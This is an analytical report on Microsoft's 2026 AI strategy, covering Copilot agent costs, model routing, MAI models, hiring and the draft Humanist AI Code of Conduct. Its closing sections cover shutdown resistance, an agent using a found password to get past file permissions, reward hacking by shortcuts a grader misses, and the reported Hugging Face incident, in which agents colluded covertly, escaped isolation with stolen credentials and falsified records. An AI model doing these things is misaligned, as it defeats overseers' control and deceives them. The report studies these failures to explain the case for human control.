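In their March memos, Nadella and Suleyman both gave the cost of running AI products as a reason to build Microsoft's own models. Nadella asked for "COGS [cost of goods sold] reduction", and Suleyman promised savings that would let Microsoft serve AI "at the immense scale required in the coming years" (Nadella and Suleyman). By the summer, though, Microsoft's own models still handled only a small share of Copilot's work.

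### Why an agent costs more than an answer

Companies that sell language models charge by the token, with one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher one for those it writes (output). For a chat answer, Copilot usually calls the model once. An agent calls it at every step, and each time it normally sends the whole job so far: the instructions, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. If the first call contains c tokens and each step adds d more, an agent that takes n steps reads this many tokens in total:

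n × c + d × n(n − 1)/2

Suppose an employee asks for a briefing on a customer, and the agent needs 20 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, writes 500 tokens at each step, and has 2,000 more to read after each one. Because it rereads everything at every step, it reads 580,000 tokens in total and writes 10,000. A single answer from the same starting material would require reading 10,000 tokens and writing 500, so the agent reads 58 times as much over its 20 steps.

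The table shows the cost of each job. The MAI price comes from LLM Reference's *MAI-Thinking-1 on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), and the Claude prices come from CloudPrice's *Azure AI Foundry models*. When Microsoft helped customers budget for Copilot Cowork in June, it assumed the model would be Opus 4.8.

| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | One chat answer | One 20-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
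| MAI-Thinking-1 | $2 / $8 | $0.02 | $1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 / $25 | $0.06 | $3.15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $0.13 | $6.30 |

The cost of the task on OpenAI's models can only be estimated roughly. In November Microsoft AI said MAI Code 2 cost about 40 percent as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5 percent as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which implies that GPT-6.1 Sol costs about an eighth as much as Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 costs the same as Opus 4.8, the task would cost about 40 cents on GPT-6.1 Sol. MAI-Thinking-1 is therefore cheap compared with Claude, but may not be compared with OpenAI's newer models.

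Sellers also charge less for text the model has recently read. For MAI-Thinking-1, the discounted price is $0.20 per million tokens, a tenth of the normal rate. In the example, 532,000 of the 580,000 input tokens are repeats, so the discount could cut the cost of the task from $1.24 to about 28 cents.

A $30 seat would pay for only nine of these tasks on Opus 4.8 at full price. Charles Lamanna said that some people testing Cowork did hundreds of tasks a week, and that Microsoft had concluded it could not offer unlimited use, according to Axios' *Microsoft weighs DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork* (2026). Someone who did 200 tasks like the one above each week would use about $2,700 of computing a month on Opus 4.8, or $1,100 on MAI-Thinking-1. The discount for repeated text would lower the MAI-Thinking-1 figure to about $245, which a flat $30 price would still not cover.

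These are list prices, which include the seller's profit. Microsoft's own costs are different, and they depend on whose model it uses.

### What Microsoft pays for other companies' models

Microsoft pays OpenAI no extra fee when Copilot uses OpenAI's models, although Microsoft still has to supply the chips. Anthropic charges for use, and Parekh reports that Microsoft is on track to pay it more than $2 billion a year to power Copilot.

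Spread over 30 million seats, $2 billion is about $5.60 per seat per month. That is nearly a fifth of the $30 list price and almost a third of the $18 a customer pays with a 40 percent discount. The actual cost per seat is somewhat lower because part of the bill presumably comes from Cowork, which customers pay for separately.

Judson Althoff, head of Microsoft's commercial business, had objected to this expense in 2025. Anthropic's models also ran on Amazon's cloud at the time, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot*, so Microsoft would be sending business to its largest cloud competitor.

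Lamanna won approval with his Excel and PowerPoint demonstrations, but he also argued that Copilot should not rely on OpenAI alone, even if Anthropic's models were not ahead. He called this reliance "model monogamy" and warned that engineers would build the product around one model's behavior, making it hard to add others later. By the time OpenAI's models caught up, Copilot could switch back to them fairly easily, so the work of adding Anthropic's models also helped Microsoft limit what it paid Anthropic.

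### How Copilot chooses a model

If the employee has left Copilot in auto mode, a model router picks the model for each request after the platform has gathered the files. Lamanna's teams built the router with their own language model, and it looks for the cheapest model that can do the job well. For example, it might send a request to tidy a column to a small MAI model, and a request for a forecast that draws on several workbooks to an OpenAI or Anthropic model. According to Millward, Nadella said in October that 90 percent of Copilot queries used auto mode.

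The savings depend on how often the router misjudges a task. If a cheap model costs s, a better one costs b, and the cheap one fails a fraction f of the time, then trying the cheap one first and redoing its failures costs on average:

s + f × b

If Copilot tries MAI-Thinking-1 first at $1.24 a task and uses Opus 4.8 at $3.15 when that fails, a 20 percent failure rate makes the average cost $1.87, about 40 percent less than using Opus every time. Counting only computing costs, trying the cheaper model first saves money as long as it fails less than about 60 percent of the time. But Copilot won't always notice a failure, and an employee who has to find a wrong formula herself loses time worth much more than two dollars. Microsoft therefore has good reason to send a difficult spreadsheet to an expensive model even when a cheaper one would probably get it right.

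The router has clearly improved Copilot's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold, according to 爱范儿's *靠押注Claude，他成了微软下一任CEO热门人选* (2026), a Chinese retelling of The Information's report on Lamanna. The article gives no figure, and Microsoft's results can't confirm the improvement. The company's overall gross margin fell 3.4 points in a year to 67.2 percent in April–June 2026, according to 新浪网's *微软FY26Q4财报一览* (2026), but that margin covers everything Microsoft sells. Copilot's could have risen while the cost of running Azure pulled the total down. On revenue of $90 billion, the overall decline cost Microsoft about $3 billion that quarter, more than Anthropic charges it in a year.

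Microsoft's own models contributed little to any improvement up to July. Bloomberg's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* (2026) reported that these models were handling tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. Copilot had 30 million paid seats, so that is less than one request a week for every 300 seats. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft was using its MAI models where they were cheaper or better suited a customer's rules on data location, while OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic. Suleyman had said in June that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what Microsoft pays Anthropic.

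### Training a smaller model for one job

Suleyman plans to cut what Microsoft pays Anthropic by using the "enterprise tuned lineages" of his March memo, such as the MAI model tuned for Excel. Tuning saves money because it lets a small model do a job that would otherwise need a large one. The computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters, so MAI-Code-1-Flash needs about a seventh as much as MAI-Thinking-1. A general-purpose model has to be large partly because people may ask it about contract law or chemistry, but a model that only edits workbooks doesn't need most of that knowledge.

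Each narrow model adds costs. It takes up memory on Microsoft's chips even when few people are using it, and engineers have to retest it whenever the product changes. Tuning should therefore save the most money on very common tasks, such as cleaning up tables in Excel, and the least on unusual requests, which small models also handle worst.

Microsoft has claimed large savings. The table combines figures Microsoft AI gave at the Build conference in June with those it published in November.

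| Microsoft's model | Compared with | Quality, by Microsoft's account | Cost relative to the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI tuned for Excel | GPT-5.4 | Comparable | As little as 10% |
| MAI tuned for McKinsey | GPT-5.5 | Better on McKinsey's tasks | 10% |
| MAI Code 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
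| MAI Code 2 Flash | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |
| MAI Cyber 2 Flash | GPT-6 Astra | Better on one security benchmark | Under 2% |

The tenfold saving in Excel is a projection of output tokens per dollar, according to a footnote to the Build keynote. Microsoft calculated it from OpenAI's public prices and its own prices adjusted for model size. But output is a small part of an agent's bill. In the 20-step example, input makes up more than 90 percent of the cost on Opus 4.8 before any discount for repeated text, so a tenfold cut in the output price alone would save less than a tenth of the total. A model with cheap tokens can also be expensive to run if it needs more steps to finish a task.

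Microsoft also doesn't pay public prices when Copilot uses GPT-5.4, so its saving is the difference in computing costs between the two models, which it has not published. The McKinsey claim is more relevant to an outside customer that would otherwise pay OpenAI's list price, but Microsoft did not say whether the tenfold saving included the cost of tuning.

In the November coding comparisons, Microsoft's prices are furthest below Anthropic's, and Anthropic's models are the ones Microsoft pays a fee to use in Copilot. If MAI Code 2 really costs 5 percent as much as Opus 5.5, Microsoft could run every coding task on it, redo one in ten on Opus, and still spend 85 percent less than if it used Opus for everything. MAI Code 2 Flash is only 35 percent cheaper than GPT-6 Luna's list price, which Microsoft doesn't pay for Copilot.

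### The Maia 200 chip

Microsoft is also trying to lower the cost of each calculation. It designs its own AI chip, the Maia 200, and adapted MAI-Thinking-1 to run on it. At Build, the company said that running MAI models entirely on the Maia 200 gave 1.4 times the performance per watt, on top of a 30 percent improvement Nadella had just described. Microsoft was testing the chip against Nvidia's GB200.

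A gain of 1.4 times means the same work takes 29 percent less electricity. Electricity is only part of the cost of running a model, and the chips are usually a larger part, so the total cost would fall by less than 29 percent. The gain is worth more in a data center that can't get more power, because the same supply could handle 40 percent more requests.

The two gains can be multiplied, to give 1.8 times as much work per watt, only if the 30 percent also measures performance per watt. The keynote does not make clear whether it does, and the figure could instead refer to performance per dollar.

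If Microsoft trains its own models, its engineers can adjust a model's design to suit the company's Maia 200 chip before training it. The chip alone is not a reason for Microsoft to train its own models, because OpenAI's models could benefit from better chips too.

### Whether the savings cover the cost of training

The final training run for MAI-Base-2 used 16,000 chips for 38 days, or 14.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $4 per chip-hour, it cost about $58 million, less than Microsoft pays Anthropic in two weeks.

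But most of the money goes to the experiments before that run, the training after it and the people who do both. Keeping 16,000 chips busy for a year would cost about $560 million at the same rate. If Suleyman's roughly 650 employees cost an average of $1 million each, the total is about $1.2 billion. To recover that, Microsoft would have to cut its Anthropic bill by around 60 percent, even if its own models cost nothing to run. These assumptions could easily be off by a factor of two, but they suggest that the present effort could pay for itself if MAI took over most of Anthropic's work in Copilot, which it was nowhere near doing in July.

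Staying at the frontier would be much harder to justify by savings on Copilot. Microsoft AI expects the computing used for frontier models to grow another thousandfold in the next few years. Even if each operation became ten times cheaper, a run that costs $58 million now would cost $5.8 billion, nearly three times the current annual payments to Anthropic. The savings will grow as Copilot uses models more, but they would have to grow enormously to cover that cost.

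Microsoft could also tune an existing model, which would cost less than training its own. In June, two weeks after announcing MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft told Axios that it might offer a tuned version of DeepSeek V4 in Cowork. Anyone can download that model, so Microsoft would pay for the tuning and the chips but not for pre-training. Customers could choose whether to use it, and their data would stay in Microsoft's cloud. The same day, Microsoft promised a low-cost model called Cowork 1 within weeks. That was probably the same project, since both descriptions mention tuning and the removal of bias.

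DeepSeek's appeal suggests that MAI-Thinking-1 was not yet ready for this work, in quality or the number of users it could serve. It also weakens the argument that Microsoft needs its own base models to reduce costs, because few options are cheaper than tuning someone else's free model. Still, a Chinese model brings political problems that a homegrown one does not, and Microsoft can't count on DeepSeek to keep giving its models away.

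Microsoft's Anthropic bill, at $2 billion a year or about $500 million a quarter, is small next to what the company spends on data centers. Its capital spending was $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* that spending was still accelerating this autumn. Microsoft's total costs can rise even if it reduces the cost of each Copilot request.

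### Charging for the work

Microsoft is also responding to the cost of agents by charging more for them. Copilot Cowork customers pay for usage on top of the seat price, in Copilot Credits that cost one cent each. The number of credits depends on which model Cowork uses, how much company information it retrieves, how many actions it takes with other tools and how long it runs. *Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) gives Microsoft's guide to what a task costs.

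| Task | Credits | Price | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Up to 300 | Up to $3 | A weekly status update for a team |
| Medium | Up to 700 | Up to $7 | A briefing document, spreadsheet and presentation for a meeting |
| Heavy | Over 700 | Over $7 | Patterns in months of data on how customers use a product |

An employee who uses Cowork for one 500-credit task a week would use about $20 of credits a month. Added to the full seat price of $30, that would bring Microsoft's monthly revenue from her to about $50.

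The seat still covers ordinary chat, Copilot inside the Office programs, and agents such as Researcher. It has usage limits, although Microsoft says most people never reach them. Those who do can switch to auto mode at no extra cost or start paying in credits. Auto mode limits what Microsoft spends on its heaviest users, because the router can move their requests to cheaper models. According to *Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026), the credits cover Cowork, Code, Autopilot and parts of Copilot in SharePoint.

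Microsoft had already introduced this kind of pricing for GitHub Copilot, which began charging by the token on 1 June. Some programmers' monthly costs then rose from $29 to nearly $750, according to the Miami Herald. Cowork arrived two weeks later with more safeguards. It is off until an administrator turns it on, and companies can set spending limits for a group or a single employee.

Small businesses will have a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, according to *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1* (Millward, 2026). That is $40, enough for only five medium tasks at the top price. A company can raise the limit, or set it to zero so that users get only what their seat includes.

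Nicole Herskowitz, a vice president in charge of Microsoft 365 and Copilot, has criticized competitors for metering everyday AI work, because "companies may ration access". The same objection applies to Cowork, since companies may let only some employees use it or set limits so low that nobody gives it the long jobs it was designed for. Still, how much Lamanna's heaviest testers used Cowork shows why Microsoft could hardly have included it in the per-seat subscription price.

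Microsoft also claims that Cowork is 30 to 40 percent cheaper per request than Anthropic's Claude Cowork. Its staff ran 12 sample requests a total of 125 times. Both products used Opus 4.8, so any saving must have come from how Microsoft finds information and runs the task, or from how it sets its prices. The comparison is of limited use to a buyer because Microsoft chose the requests, priced Claude Cowork at Anthropic's developer rates and left out the cost of the Copilot seat.

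How Microsoft charges also affects who benefits from a cheaper model. Customers with a Copilot seat pay $30 whichever model they get, so Microsoft keeps whatever it saves by replacing Claude with MAI. In Cowork, the price of a task depends partly on the model, and Microsoft has told customers to expect lower costs as models improve. Much of that saving should therefore go to customers, and Microsoft will earn more from Cowork only if lower prices lead customers to give it enough extra work.

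## Who joined the superintelligence team, and Eric Boyd's move to Anthropic

Suleyman needed researchers who could build models good enough to replace some of those Microsoft gets from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the spring of 2026 he hired at least ten people from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. One of them, Ali Farhadi, was running the superintelligence team by August. Eric Boyd, who had run the Microsoft platform that hosts other companies' models, left for Anthropic during the same weeks that Suleyman was hiring from Ai2.

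### The first team

The team started in November 2025 with existing Microsoft staff. They included Karén Simonyan, the chief scientist, and researchers hired earlier from Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Goldman and Kahn. Suleyman told Axios that he wanted people with "more fundamental research capabilities" and that the team would need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. The team announced MAI-Base-2 after 11 months, so his forecast was reasonable, although a base model is not a finished product.

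Suleyman (2025) called the team "small but exceptional" in *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* but didn't give a number. In May, Business Insider counted roughly 650 employees in his whole organization, so the superintelligence team was no larger than that.

In April Suleyman told VentureBeat that 10 people had built the speech model and fewer than 10 the image model. He described rooms of 50 or 60 people at round tables, "vibe coding" (describing a program in plain language and letting an AI write it) from morning till night. Both the speech and image models were small and specialized, though, and their makers relied on other people to run the chips and obtain the data. A model like MAI-Base-2 almost certainly needs a much larger group.

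Suleyman would not tell Goldman and Kahn how many chips the team had, but it had at least 16,000 by the time it trained MAI-Base-2. Nadella has been closely involved in planning for more. In the spring he flew to Miami, where the whole team was meeting for a week, to explain how much computing power it would get over the next two to four years.

### The researchers from Ai2

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014. Ai2 publishes its models' weights, training data and code so that anyone can reproduce them, while most leading AI companies keep their methods secret. Its best-known language models are called OLMo. Farhadi, a computer vision specialist, sold a start-up to Apple in 2020 for an estimated $200 million and became Ai2's chief executive in 2023.

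Ai2 announced Farhadi's departure on 12 March, five days before Nadella reorganized Copilot. A week after the reorganization, GeekWire reported that he was joining Suleyman with three colleagues:

- Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo
- Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, a family of models that handle images as well as text
- Sophie Lebrecht, Ai2's former chief operating officer

Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington. By May, GeekWire had found at least six more former Ai2 researchers at Microsoft: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. By then, Microsoft had hired the core of the OLMo team.

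They left largely because Ai2 could not afford to compete at the frontier. Bill Hilf, its board chair, said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." Ai2's main backer, a foundation created under Allen's instructions, was also replacing its annual funding with grants for specific proposals. People familiar with the change expected it to favor practical uses of AI over building open models.

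The difference in resources was large. Hajishirzi had helped lead a project to build open models for science, which the National Science Foundation and Nvidia funded with $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. At $4 per chip-hour, the final training run for MAI-Base-2 alone cost nearly twice that annual amount.

Microsoft gained people who were used to getting good results with limited computing power. It assigned them to the team's main models and to post-training, the later stages of training, where Microsoft AI had little experience and probably needed them most. They arrived too late to influence MAI-Thinking-1 much, as it came out on 2 June. A reasoning model built on MAI-Base-2 would be better evidence of how much they have helped.

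Open research lost some of its most productive people. Farhadi told GeekWire in August that he was still "a big advocate of open source" and did not rule out open models from Microsoft, but none seemed likely soon.

### Farhadi's plan for the team

Farhadi joined as a corporate vice president under Suleyman, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft’s latest AI hire frees Mustafa Suleyman to chase superintelligence*. By August, GeekWire was calling Farhadi the head of the superintelligence team, which Suleyman had announced nine months earlier that he would lead himself. GeekWire's profile does not explain how Farhadi and Simonyan divide the work.

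The two leaders make different cases for self-sufficiency. Suleyman talks mainly about models. He told VentureBeat that Microsoft must be able to supply the best ones itself "if Microsoft ever needs it" and be "completely independent". Farhadi puts more emphasis on Microsoft's other strengths. He argues that AI is moving from a "Frontier Lab" era, when the aim was to train the best model, to a "Frontier Ecosystem" era, when a company also has to connect its models to customers' data and software. He says few companies have all the necessary parts, especially if customers also have to trust them. He expects companies to compete on cost, reliability and specialization more than on benchmark scores.

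This view is convenient for a company whose models trail OpenAI's. The results from the tuned Excel model suggest it is partly right. But Microsoft also had the data, software and customers in 2025, and Copilot was still poor at spreadsheets until Microsoft paid Anthropic for a better model.

Farhadi calls tuning "a no-brainer" when a specialized model can match a general one at a fraction of the cost. The team's most ambitious example is a health model it is developing with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, using clinical records with patients' identities removed. Mayo will use the model in its own hospitals first and can then offer it to others through Foundry. Microsoft AI says in *Building a hill-climbing machine* that Mayo will own the model.

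Ownership matters because tuning can reveal more than a company's data. Farhadi said a company's intellectual property "is also how you work". Two insurers might hold similar records but spot fraudulent claims differently. A model trained on the steps one insurer's staff take would learn their method, and the insurer would not want a competitor to benefit from it through a shared model.

Tuning could also keep customers with Microsoft. A company that has spent months training an MAI model on its own procedures will find that model harder to replace, even though Nadella told investors in July that every model was substitutable. The right to keep the model would help the customer only if it could also run and update the model without Microsoft.

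Farhadi shows little interest in the grander goals the team's name suggests. When GeekWire asked him about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means."

### A research group that did not stay

Microsoft also transferred researchers from elsewhere in the company, with less success. In early September it moved AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people in Microsoft Research, into Microsoft AI. The group built tools for agents and looked for new model designs. John Langford, who had helped found it, left soon afterwards and explained why in *The End of AI Frontiers* (Langford, 2026). He wrote that the other founding leaders seemed to have come to "a similar conclusion".

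Langford says that the leaders who came from Inflection believe in scaling, which means using more computing power and better data, and are "aggressively not research". He accepts that scaling brings more predictable returns but argues that new designs can save a lot of money. He points to experiments at ByteDance suggesting that a variant of one of his group's designs might perform like a model twice its size. This gain might not carry over to the largest models.

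This account gives one side of a dispute, and Langford spent at most two months in Microsoft AI. Based on MAI-Base-2's announcement date and training time, its training must have begun by about 7 September, just as Langford's group arrived. Suleyman's team could hardly have changed the design at that point. The team's technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 also describes many careful experiments, but most of them compare variations on familiar designs, and Langford wanted to try less familiar ones.

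Even so, his account is a bad sign for a team that had said it wanted fundamental researchers. Microsoft AI gained a group that already knew the company, but within about two months it had lost at least one of the group's founders, and probably all of them.

### Boyd's job and why Anthropic wanted him

Boyd joined Microsoft in 2009 to work on Bing's advertising. He became president of its AI Platform in 2015, and Nadella later asked him to lead Azure's AI team. He oversaw about 1,500 people, according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Hires Microsoft AI Executive*, which cites Bloomberg. He reported to Jay Parikh, a former Meta executive who runs CoreAI, Microsoft's organization for AI infrastructure and developer tools.

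Boyd's team built Foundry and did the hardware and software engineering needed to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on Azure, according to Redmondmag's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief*. A large model has to be spread over many chips, and the software must distribute requests among them, keep answers fast and continue running when a chip fails. Few people have done this for two of the world's most heavily used model families.

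GeekWire reported at the end of March that Boyd was leaving Microsoft after nearly 17 years. On 7 April he announced that he was Anthropic's new head of infrastructure.

Anthropic was growing faster than it could easily add computing capacity. Its run-rate revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year) had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to CRN's *Anthropic Taps Microsoft Azure AI Veteran For Infrastructure Role*. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year had doubled since February, to over 1,000. If its computing needs grew in line with revenue, Anthropic would have needed more than three times as much capacity in little over three months.

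Anthropic was already planning to spend $50 billion on American data centers, starting in Texas and New York. Just before Boyd's appointment, it also expanded a deal with Google for AI chips called TPUs. Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief* reports that the deal covers several gigawatts of capacity, the first of it due in 2027. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A company that builds its own data centers needs people experienced in engineering work that it could otherwise leave to a cloud provider.

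CRN, GeekWire and Thurrott did not name a successor to Boyd, so Parikh presumably took charge of the team at first. Parikh was also losing Julia Liuson, who had run Microsoft's division for software developers since 2021 and was retiring at about the same time. GeekWire reported that Microsoft had not publicly named her replacement.

### Whether the reorganization caused Boyd to leave

News of Boyd's departure came two weeks after the Copilot announcement, and some commentators connected the two. Gadget Hacks's account of the new structure cited his departure as a sign that Microsoft was losing experienced people. Thurrott thought it was easy to see why Boyd would want to leave Copilot for a more successful AI.

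Boyd worked in the cloud organization and did not run Copilot, although his platform supplied computing and models to the Copilot apps. Nadella's March memo did not change his job or his boss. Neither he nor Parikh was on the Copilot Leadership Team.

Executive departures are also common at a company the size of Microsoft. CRN's *25 Big Microsoft Executive Departures So Far In 2025* (2025) lists 25 in only part of that year. If 25 departures were spread evenly over a full year, the chance of at least one in any two weeks would be about 60 percent. The chance of losing someone as closely involved with AI as Boyd is lower, but a two-week gap is still weak evidence of a connection.

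Two weeks is also a short time to leave a job after 17 years and accept another. When Boyd announced his departure, he promised "more to come next week", so he very likely had the Anthropic job already, and the talks had probably begun before 17 March. He could have heard about the reorganization before it became public, but nothing he wrote suggests that it influenced him. He said he was drawn by Anthropic's models and culture, and by the progress of Claude Code over the previous two months. He may have had other reasons, since people rarely criticize an old employer when announcing a new job.

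### What Boyd's move means for Microsoft

Boyd's move matters more for Microsoft's relationship with Anthropic than for the reorganization. Anthropic supplies models for Copilot, buys hosting for them from Azure, and competes with Microsoft by selling Claude Cowork to the same companies that buy Copilot.

Boyd had seen the hosting business from Microsoft's side, so he would know roughly what it costs Azure to run Claude, where the delays occur and what Microsoft finds hard to provide. He presumably has to keep Microsoft's confidential information secret, but he still knows which technical problems are difficult. That should help Anthropic negotiate for capacity or decide which work to move to its own data centers. It could help Microsoft too, because an infrastructure chief who knows Azure well can fix problems there faster, and Copilot's users would notice if Claude were slow.

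Microsoft also hires from its partners, and Suleyman's team included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic before Boyd left. But the exchange was uneven that spring, because Suleyman was hiring people to build models while Anthropic hired Boyd, who knew how to run them for millions of customers. If Anthropic learns to run its models at that scale in its own data centers, it will depend less on Azure, possibly before Microsoft's models are good enough to replace Claude in Copilot.

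## What Microsoft means by superintelligence and how it proposes to control it

Suleyman's team has "superintelligence" in its name, although its models so far mostly transcribe speech, make images and write code. He explained what he meant by the word when he announced the team in November 2025. In September 2026, Microsoft released draft rules for its models but had not yet used the rules to train any of them.

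### What Suleyman means by the word

Suleyman distinguishes superintelligence from AGI, which he describes as AI that matches human performance at all tasks. Superintelligence goes far beyond that because the system has learned how to learn, so it would probably keep improving.

The same ability makes it hard to control. Suleyman separates containment, which means securing a system and limiting what it can do, from alignment, which means making it "care" enough about people not to harm them. If a system keeps changing, its developers have to keep containing and aligning it for as long as it exists. Every other company and government with such a system would have to do the same. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee this.

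Suleyman proposes building a more limited kind of superintelligence. Humanist superintelligence, as he describes it, solves particular problems, tends to stay within one domain and has real limits on what it can do by itself. He calls it humanist because it puts people's interests before the technology, and because he credits the humanist tradition with defending dignity and freedom. He thinks developers should put avoiding harm ahead of speeding up.

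In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) wrote that such AI must "forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was prepared to give up some capability to keep people in control. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

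Suleyman's main example is medicine. Every issue of the New England Journal of Medicine describes a difficult case for readers to diagnose. Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of these cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent at best and ordered many more expensive tests. The journal chooses these cases because they are hard, so the result doesn't show how MAI-DxO would compare with doctors on ordinary patients. The example also shows why Suleyman likes specialized systems. A hospital can check a diagnosis against what the patient turns out to have, and a system that only diagnoses doesn't need access to bank accounts or the ability to send emails.

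But MAI-DxO is an orchestrator, a program that directs language models through the steps of a diagnosis. Such a system can be limited to medicine even if the models it directs can also write software or legal letters, so part of the safety comes from the orchestrator.

Suleyman's other examples are much broader, so his preference for narrow systems is a tendency rather than a firm limit. He wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported, which would span many domains. He also expects AI to help design batteries, improve supply chains and "finally crack fusion power".

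### How this fits the March memo

In a March memo, Suleyman told employees that creating superintelligence was his overriding mission. He also promised models tuned for businesses and large savings on running Microsoft's products.

These goals are more compatible than they first appear. The narrow focus that makes the Excel model cheap also makes it easier to supervise. The health model that Microsoft is developing with the Mayo Clinic would also fit both the essay and the memo, because it is limited to medicine and is a product for a paying customer.

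The base models are harder to reconcile with the essay. To make good specialized models, the team first trains a large general one and competes with OpenAI on how well it predicts many kinds of text. MAI-Base-2 is far short of superintelligence, but it is a step toward the general kind, which Suleyman says nobody knows how to control. His argument that narrow systems are safer applies to the Excel model and perhaps to the Mayo model, but not to the general models they come from.

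### The draft Code of Conduct

Microsoft published the draft rules on 14 September 2026 as Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. The draft is 37 pages long (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for Microsoft's future models. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that it had been in development for five to six months, so the work began within about a month of the Copilot reorganization.

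The draft gives human control priority over a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). This priority matters most when someone wants to turn the model off. A model whose only goal is to finish its task has an incentive to resist shutdown, because it can't finish once it is off. Putting human control first should remove that incentive.

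A model must therefore never resist correction or shutdown. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that a model must also communicate in ways people can understand and may not hide its reasoning. This supports the shutdown rule, since people can only stop a bad plan in time if they can see it. When a model can't complete a task within the rules, it must fail the task rather than work around the rules.

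Microsoft opened the draft Code to public comment in *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026) and plans to use a revised version to guide model development from 2027. Consulting before training is sensible, because critics may find contradictions while they are still easy to fix. But it also means that the seven models Microsoft released in November probably came too early to reflect the Code.

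*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others it hosts. This is a large gap for Copilot's users, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models still handled most of Copilot's work in July. In auto mode, Copilot could send one request to a model that follows the Code and the next to a model that follows another company's rules, and the employee might not notice. Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude also has a gap, since it covers the main models Anthropic sells but not necessarily those it uses only internally or for research.

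### When a rule gets in the way of the task

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send her directors a forecast by nine the next morning. The agent runs on a future MAI model trained to follow the Code. During the night it finds that her account can't open the file with the regional figures. It also finds an old email in which a colleague pasted the password. Using the password would let the agent finish the forecast, and nobody has told it not to.

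Under the Code, the agent should not use the password and should tell the manager which file it couldn't open. The company's permissions are one way people control what the agent can read, and human control takes priority over finishing the forecast. If an administrator notices something odd and tells the agent to stop, it should do so at once, even if it needs only another minute to finish.

The rule may leave the manager with nothing to show her directors, even though using the password might have done no harm. The agent also has to tell a workaround from a legitimate alternative. For example, it can probably use the same figures if they appear in a presentation she is allowed to open. A 37-page document can't list every such case, so the model will need judgment as well as rules.

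Training a model to behave this way is harder than writing the rule, because reinforcement learning favors whatever the grader scores highly. Suppose a finished forecast scores 1 and an honest report of failure scores 0. The grader catches a forbidden shortcut with probability p and gives it a penalty of k. On average, the shortcut then scores:

(1 − p) − p × k

This is positive whenever p is less than 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 9, the grader has to catch more than one in ten shortcuts before honesty scores better. With no penalty, it would have to catch all of them for honesty and shortcuts to score equally.

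The Code requires a model to treat any violation as a failure. If Microsoft gave violations the same score as honest failures, k would be zero and training would favor shortcuts that the grader missed. To avoid this, Microsoft would have to score violations lower than honest failures and detect violations reliably.

*A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026) describes the Hugging Face incident, in which about 1,200 agents were told only to score as high as possible on a benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they built a message board inside an internal software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They also broke out onto the internet using stolen credentials and an unknown security flaw, and falsified records of what they had done. An agent that followed Microsoft's Code would have accepted a lower score instead of doing these things.

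### The dispute with Anthropic

Suleyman described the incident in an essay he published two days after the Code. Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) calls it a personal essay, so it may not represent Microsoft's position. The essay criticizes the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses to train Claude. Suleyman objects to Anthropic describing Claude as a possible moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter for its own sake.

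Suleyman had been making a version of this argument for a year. In August 2025 he wrote that companies should build AI "for people; not to be a digital person" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He wanted AI that never claims to have feelings or to suffer. In June 2026 he suggested that Claude might have absorbed ideas about itself because Anthropic had written them into its instructions, according to eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’*.

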